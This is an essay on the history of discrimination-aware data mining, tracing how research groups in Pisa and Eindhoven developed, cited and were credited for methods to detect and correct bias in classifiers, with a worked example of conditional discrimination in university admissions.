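In October 2009 Calders began a project with Bart Custers and Bart Schermer, of Leiden University's law faculty, and Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa. The Dutch research council, NWO, funded it under a new programme on responsible innovation. According to Custers, they wanted to find out how far legal and ethical rules could be built into data-mining algorithms, and they tested their ideas on data from police and justice departments. A panel from government and industry commented on the results.

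The project was planned for one year, but the team continued after it encountered the redlining effect in its own work. Police records pose a further difficulty because, as Custers points out, if officers patrol only minority neighbourhoods, a search of their database for criminals will find only minority criminals. Changing the labels does not solve this problem, because it cannot add people who were never recorded.

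In *Responsibly Innovating Data Mining and Profiling Tools* (2014), Custers and Schermer concluded that restricting access to data was increasingly ineffective, and that the law should focus on how organisations use data and on holding them responsible. The Eindhoven methods give a practical reason for this view, since a bureau that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot calculate a discrimination score for ethnicity or reweigh its records. Much of the project's work appeared in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013), which the four edited.

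### Differences with a legitimate explanation

Kamiran and Calders acknowledged in their 2011 article that a score of zero is the wrong target if part of the difference between two groups has a legitimate cause. For example, if more men than women have had several accidents, an insurer may refuse more men for that reason. Forcing the refusal rates to be equal would then be unfair to careful men or too lenient on careless ones.

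The group's reply was to remove only the part of the gap that a legitimate attribute cannot explain. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), illustrate this with an imaginary university that has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

| Programme | Women accepted | Men accepted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% of 800 | 25% of 200 | 20% |
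| Computer science | 35% of 200 | 45% of 800 | 40% |
| All | 19% | 41% | |

The overall gap is 22 points. To find out how much of it the choice of programme explains, they assume that a fair university would have accepted both sexes at the average rate for each programme. The acceptance rate would then have been 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% for men and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% for women. The explainable part is therefore 12 points, and it arises because more women applied to the more competitive programme. They call the remaining 10 points bad discrimination.

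The result depends on the choice of the fair rate. If it were the university's actual acceptance rate for each programme, 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science, the explainable part would be 15.6 points and the bad part only 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected these rates because medicine looks more selective than it should when most of its applicants are women who faced discrimination. Using its recorded rate would transfer the prejudice from the women to the programme, a form of redlining.

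They then adapted massaging to work within each programme. The adapted method promotes 40 women in medicine and 10 in computer science, and demotes 10 men in medicine and 40 in computer science. The original method would have swapped 110 pairs to make the overall rates equal, which would have given women an advantage over men who applied to the same programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that the earlier methods also produced such reverse discrimination on real data when the researchers treated marital status, age or working hours as a legitimate explanation.

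Žliobaitė and colleagues left it to the law or to experts in the field to decide which explanations are legitimate. In the census data, an attribute called "relationship" accounts for much of the income gap between the sexes, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it partly records sex. Working hours are a more plausible reason for a difference in pay. But the method assumes that past discrimination acted directly on the decision, so, like situation testing, it would not detect discrimination by an employer who gave women fewer hours because of their sex.

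Among the ten job applicants, no men applied for jobs in education, so there is no male rate to average with the women's rate of zero. If an analyst accepts zero as the fair rate for those jobs, the type of job explains 55 points, more than the whole gap of 40, and the companies appear to have favoured women by 15 points. That result is badly wrong if the companies refused the three education applicants because they were women.

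### Calders's later view

By 2024 Calders had come to regard choosing one fairness measure and optimising it as the "old way". In the slides for a keynote that year, *Unfair you say?*, Calders argues that the right correction depends on how the bias arose, and that data alone often cannot reveal this.

One of his examples has a population of four women and four men, half of each group with a favourable label. The sample omits one woman with an unfavourable label and one man with a favourable label, so two of the three women in it have a favourable label, compared with one of the three men. If an analyst who believes that the sexes are equally qualified requires a classifier to have a discrimination score of zero on this sample, the classifier will discriminate against women, because the belief concerns the whole population and the sample is skewed.

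People therefore have to state what they think a fair world would look like and how the data came to differ from it. Researchers can sometimes check whether these assumptions are consistent with the data. Calders ends the slides by defining ethical machine learning as "maximizing accuracy in a fair world". He now considers such assumptions unavoidable, but in 2011 he and Kamiran measured accuracy against the recorded labels because they did not want to assume which were wrong.

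He adds that optimisation can have bad effects even when all the assumptions are right. One popular criterion, equalised odds, requires a classifier to have the same error rates for both groups, both among people who deserve a favourable outcome and among those who do not. If the classifier can predict better for one group than for the other, satisfying the criterion may require deliberately misclassifying some members of the first group. Different methods can also reach similar fairness scores while treating individuals very differently.

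For this reason Calders wants explanations of a model's decisions as well as scores. With Sofie Goethals and David Martens, he developed a method that looks for changes to a person's attributes that would reverse a prediction, and counts how often each attribute changes. They applied it to a model that predicts which pupils will do better than average. In three cases a boy would have received the better prediction if he had been a girl, and the reverse never happened. Girls also outperformed boys in both schools, but they were at an indirect disadvantage because more boys attended the better school. A discrimination score would have combined these opposite effects into one number.

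## From 2009 on: how the two groups cited each other, worked together and were credited

### The visit to Pisa in 2008

The two groups met before the Eindhoven group had published anything on discrimination. In the autumn of 2008 Calders spent eleven days in Pisa under a mobility scheme of CNR, Italy's national research council. *Research Activities During Visit of 22/9—3/10 at CNR, Pisa* (Calders, 2008) lists the meetings day by day. On 23 September, Kamiran gave a talk called "Classification without Discrimination" and Turini gave one called "Discrimination aware Data Mining".

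The Eindhoven group already had a method. Calders cites an unpublished manuscript that he and Kamiran had written in 2008, and the procedure he summarises is massaging. They published it the following February in *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009), with tests on credit-approval data. The Pisa group was further along. Ruggieri and colleagues had submitted their long journal article in July 2008, and the conference paper came out that August.

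Each group therefore seems to have had its own method before the visit, and the methods have little in common. Calders called the two lines of work orthogonal. It is less certain that Eindhoven chose the topic independently. The Pisa paper had been out for about a month when Kamiran gave his talk, and Calders does not say when the Eindhoven work began or what prompted it. A reference to Pisa in the Karachi paper would not show that the topic came from Pisa, because by then Kamiran and Calders had known the Pisa work for months.

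On its *Fairness-aware AI* project page, TU Eindhoven describes "predictive modeling with independency constraints" as "pioneered in 2008" by Calders and Kamiran. The manuscript and the talk support that date for the problem of training classifiers, but the Pisa group had already published work that used data mining to study discrimination. The University of Antwerp's catalogue entry for *Classifying without discriminating* dates the Karachi conference to February 2008. This must be a mistake, since the proceedings appeared in 2009 and Calders was still calling the work a manuscript in the autumn of 2008.

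### What the groups took from each other

Ruggieri and colleagues revised their article in June 2009, and the published version cites the Karachi paper as an example of preventing discrimination by altering the training data. They give its title as "Classification without discrimination", which was the title of the manuscript and of Kamiran's talk in Pisa but not of the published paper, so they probably knew the work from the visit.

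The Eindhoven group adopted the Pisa group's vocabulary. Kamiran and Calders called their second paper of 2009 "Discrimination-aware classification", and they listed "discrimination-aware data mining" among the keywords of their 2011 article. But they credited themselves with the problem of learning a fair classifier. In a workshop paper of December 2009, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy cited the Pisa group's papers of 2008 and 2009 but traced the idea of independent predictions to Kamiran and Calders's Karachi paper. Two years later, Kamiran and Calders wrote that discrimination-aware classification "originally stems from" their own papers of 2009.

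In the same article they describe their work as a "logical following step after the detection of discrimination". The order is only a logical one and does not mean that Eindhoven built on Pisa's results. Massaging uses none of Pisa's rules, and Kamiran had presented his work in Pisa within weeks of the first Pisa paper.

Both groups also wrote about redlining. Pedreschi and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2008 paper that removing all discriminatory attributes is "not enough" when other background knowledge is available. Kamiran and Calders cite only their own Karachi paper for the term "redlining effect". The Pisa group therefore published the general point first, though it proved the point for rules, while the Eindhoven group measured the effect in trained classifiers.

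During the visit the researchers also planned joint work on a problem that neither group had solved. A bank's records may be biased against an ethnic group even if they don't include anyone's ethnicity. The Pisa group could find discrimination in such records using census figures, but massaging does not work on them because there is no way to tell whose labels to change. The researchers proposed adding a column with an estimate of each person's ethnicity. For example, an applicant from a neighbourhood that is 80% black might count as black with a probability of 0.8.

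Calders notes that such estimates can conflict, as when a postcode suggests that someone is black but their income and housing suggest otherwise. The researchers agreed to combine such clues using existing tools, such as Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from several related pieces of evidence, rather than invent a new method. They also discussed "a two-step reweighing approach" to account for the remaining uncertainty. The Eindhoven group first published reweighing in the workshop paper of December 2009, so the method may owe something to these conversations. Calders does not say who proposed it.

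They had a second use in mind for the Eindhoven methods. CNR researchers were trying to predict tax evasion, but they knew the truth about only a small, carefully selected part of the tax filings. Calders suggested labelling the other filings as honest for the time being and treating "checked or unchecked" as the sensitive attribute. A classifier trained not to discriminate between the two groups would then predict fraud equally often in both. This assumes that fraud is equally common in both groups, which is doubtful if the tax offices had picked the most suspicious filings, and Calders allowed the user to set a different ratio.

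Calders expected joint publications on classification with a missing sensitive attribute. Neither group's main journal article cites such a publication, and the methods that Kamiran and Calders published in 2011 still need the sensitive attribute in the training data.

### Joint statement, workshops and book

In October 2011 Pedreschi and eleven other computer scientists and lawyers published *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, a statement of research aims. The signatories included Fosca Giannotti, also from Pisa, and all four leaders of the Dutch project: Calders, Custers, Schermer and Zarsky.

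The statement distinguishes extracting knowledge from data, which threatens privacy, from using that knowledge in decisions, which can lead to discrimination. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that researchers have to deal with both dangers together. Even if a hospital protects every patient's record while building a model that predicts a disease, an insurer could still use the model to turn people away. Privacy techniques can also help fight discrimination, because analysts need very sensitive data to look for it, and people have to be able to release that data safely.

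The statement ends with ten research questions. One is how far "discrimination on the basis of a higher risk" should count as discriminatory, and whether that is a matter for law or for ethics. Eindhoven published a method the same year for separating explainable from unexplainable differences, but someone has to answer this question before the method can be used to calculate them.

Another question is how to prove software makers' claims that their software is fair, and how authorities could check them. The Pisa group had part of an answer. Ruggieri and colleagues had pointed out that their discovery methods also work on the decisions of a classifier, so an inspector could use them to find suspicious disparities. Failing to find any would not prove that the software was fair, because the search depends on what the analyst supplies. A third question is what incentive companies have to adopt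 fair techniques, and whether legislators should provide one, for instance through compulsory certification.

On 10 December 2012, Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė held a half-day workshop on discrimination and privacy at ICDM 2012, a data-mining conference in Brussels. Two of the seven papers had authors from Pisa. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini presented their work on gender discrimination in project funding. Pedreschi, Giannotti and Anna Monreale wrote with Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer of Tarragona about protecting privacy and preventing discrimination in the same pattern-mining process. Kamiran, Verwer and two others presented a paper on classifying socially sensitive data.

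The programme also shows that the subject had spread beyond the two groups. Chris Clifton, whose 2003 tutorial had warned of classifiers that discriminate in home loans, co-wrote a paper on classification. Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues contributed "Considerations on Fairness-aware Data Mining", and "fairness-aware" would later replace "discrimination-aware" in the name of the field.

In 2013 Custers and colleagues published the book that came out of the Dutch project. They placed two chapters from Pisa, one on discovering discrimination and one surveying the literature, in a part on possible problems. The chapters in which Calders and his co-authors describe their techniques are in a part called "Solutions in Code". A reader of the table of contents would conclude that Pisa worked on detecting discrimination and Eindhoven on correcting it.

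Calders and Ruggieri worked together again on a workshop about bias and fairness in AI, held online on 18 September 2020 as part of ECML-PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. The organisers accepted 7 of 21 submissions and then invited extended papers for a special section of the journal *SIGKDD Explorations*. In *Introduction to The Special Section on Bias and Fairness in AI*, Calders, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2021) wrote that research on fairness in machine learning and data mining "took off in 2008-2010". They cited Pisa's 2008 paper for discovering discrimination in databases. They cited the Eindhoven workshop paper of December 2009 and the naive Bayes paper by Calders and Verwer for classifiers with independence constraints. They did not cite the Karachi paper, which came before both.

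This is the closest the two groups have come to an agreed history, because Calders, Pechenizkiy and Ruggieri all signed it, though all three have a stake in the date. The six articles in the special section cover topics such as choosing among definitions of fairness, training fair classifiers, and the diversity of viewpoints in search results. None is about searching records of past decisions, the problem the Pisa group started with.

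### How later accounts divide the credit

Outsiders were crediting the two groups by the mid-2010s. *Fairness Constraints* (2015), which proposes a way to train fair classifiers, describes the Pisa work first and then refers to "a few pieces of work" that have since addressed limiting discrimination. TU Eindhoven gave its own account in *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an interview with Pechenizkiy. The table compares these two accounts with those by members of the groups.

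| Account | Credit to Pisa | Credit to Eindhoven |
|---|---|---|
| Ruggieri and colleagues, 2010 | Discovering discrimination with data mining; correcting finished classifiers | Altering the training data |
| Kamiran and Calders, 2011 | Detecting discrimination | Learning classifiers from discriminatory data |
| *Fairness Constraints*, 2015 | A measure of discrimination for rule-based classifiers | Altering the training data |
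| Calders and colleagues, 2021 | Discovering discrimination in databases | Classifiers with independence constraints |
| TU Eindhoven, 2021 | None | The first doctoral thesis on the subject; fair decision trees |

*Fairness Constraints* describes Pisa's contribution too narrowly. Ruggieri and colleagues used rules to search any table of decisions, including decisions made by people, not just those made by a rule-based classifier.

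The division into discovery at Pisa and prevention at Eindhoven came from the researchers themselves. After his visit in 2008, Calders wrote down two research questions: how to find the regions of a dataset where discrimination is particularly high, and how to train an unbiased classifier on biased data. But he presented them as parts of one joint topic, with members of both groups as collaborators.

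The division fits the best-known papers better than it fits the groups. Pisa had corrected discriminatory rules in classifiers by 2009, and in 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini changed the labels of probable victims before training. Kamiran and Calders considered the 2011 method "very close" to massaging, especially if massaging chooses the people to relabel by looking at similar cases. The one large difference they saw was that massaging stops after changing the fewest labels needed to make the overall acceptance rates equal, while the Pisa method continues until similar people have similar outcomes.

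They thought that Pisa's corrected data would probably be more desirable legally, because fewer unexplained differences between similar people would remain. They were unsure whether a classifier trained on such data would be free of discrimination as they measured it. The doubt is reasonable, since comparing similar people does not necessarily equalize overall acceptance rates. If men and women differ in their qualifications, a large gap may remain.

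Besides its work on discovering discrimination, the Pisa group contributed to how researchers classify methods for preventing it. By August 2009 Ruggieri and colleagues had outlined three prevention strategies, and in 2013 Kamiran and colleagues arranged their own techniques in much the same way. Researchers still commonly call these strategies pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

The Eindhoven group also did some work that counts as discrimination discovery. Separating the explainable part of an acceptance gap from the rest requires an analyst to examine past decisions, but not to train a classifier. Kamiran and Calders proposed extending the Pisa group's comparison of similar people to cases where a difference has a legitimate cause. In car insurance, for example, the program could give extra weight to the number of past accidents when it looks for similar drivers. Calders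 later returned to situation testing with Daphne Lenders.

Recent publications still cite both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites Eindhoven's papers on correcting data and on decision trees, and the Pisa paper on situation testing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Pisa's study of ways to rank discriminatory rules and the survey by Romei and Ruggieri. These citations are evidence that researchers still find the papers useful, but weak evidence about who started what. The title of *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) is also weak evidence. Eindhoven's first paper appeared fifteen years earlier, in 2009, but fifteen is a round number and may reflect only the period under review.

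Hutchinson and Mitchell begin their history much earlier, with the research on fair tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This is compatible with the account by Calders and colleagues, which dates the take-off to 2008–2010, because that account refers to data mining and machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell's history does contradict any claim that the two groups were the first to define fairness mathematically.

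The Eindhoven group received the clearest formal recognition. In September 2020 Calders and Verwer won a Test of Time Award for their 2010 naive Bayes paper. According to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), the awards chairs called it "highly-influential" and "visionary", and ahead of the current trend towards fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. The award recognised the paper's influence more than the performance of its algorithms, since Kamiran and Calders had already achieved better results by correcting the training data. Kamiran had worked on the problem from the beginning, but did not share the award because he was not an author of that paper.

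Pechenizkiy gives Kamiran more credit in the 2021 interview, calling his dissertation the first on fairness-aware machine learning. Kamiran received his doctorate in October 2011. Pechenizkiy also says the group's decision trees work better than "cleaning away" bias before training. But in their 2011 comparison on census data, Kamiran and Calders found that correcting the training data performed about as well as the trees and had the advantage of working with any type of classifier.
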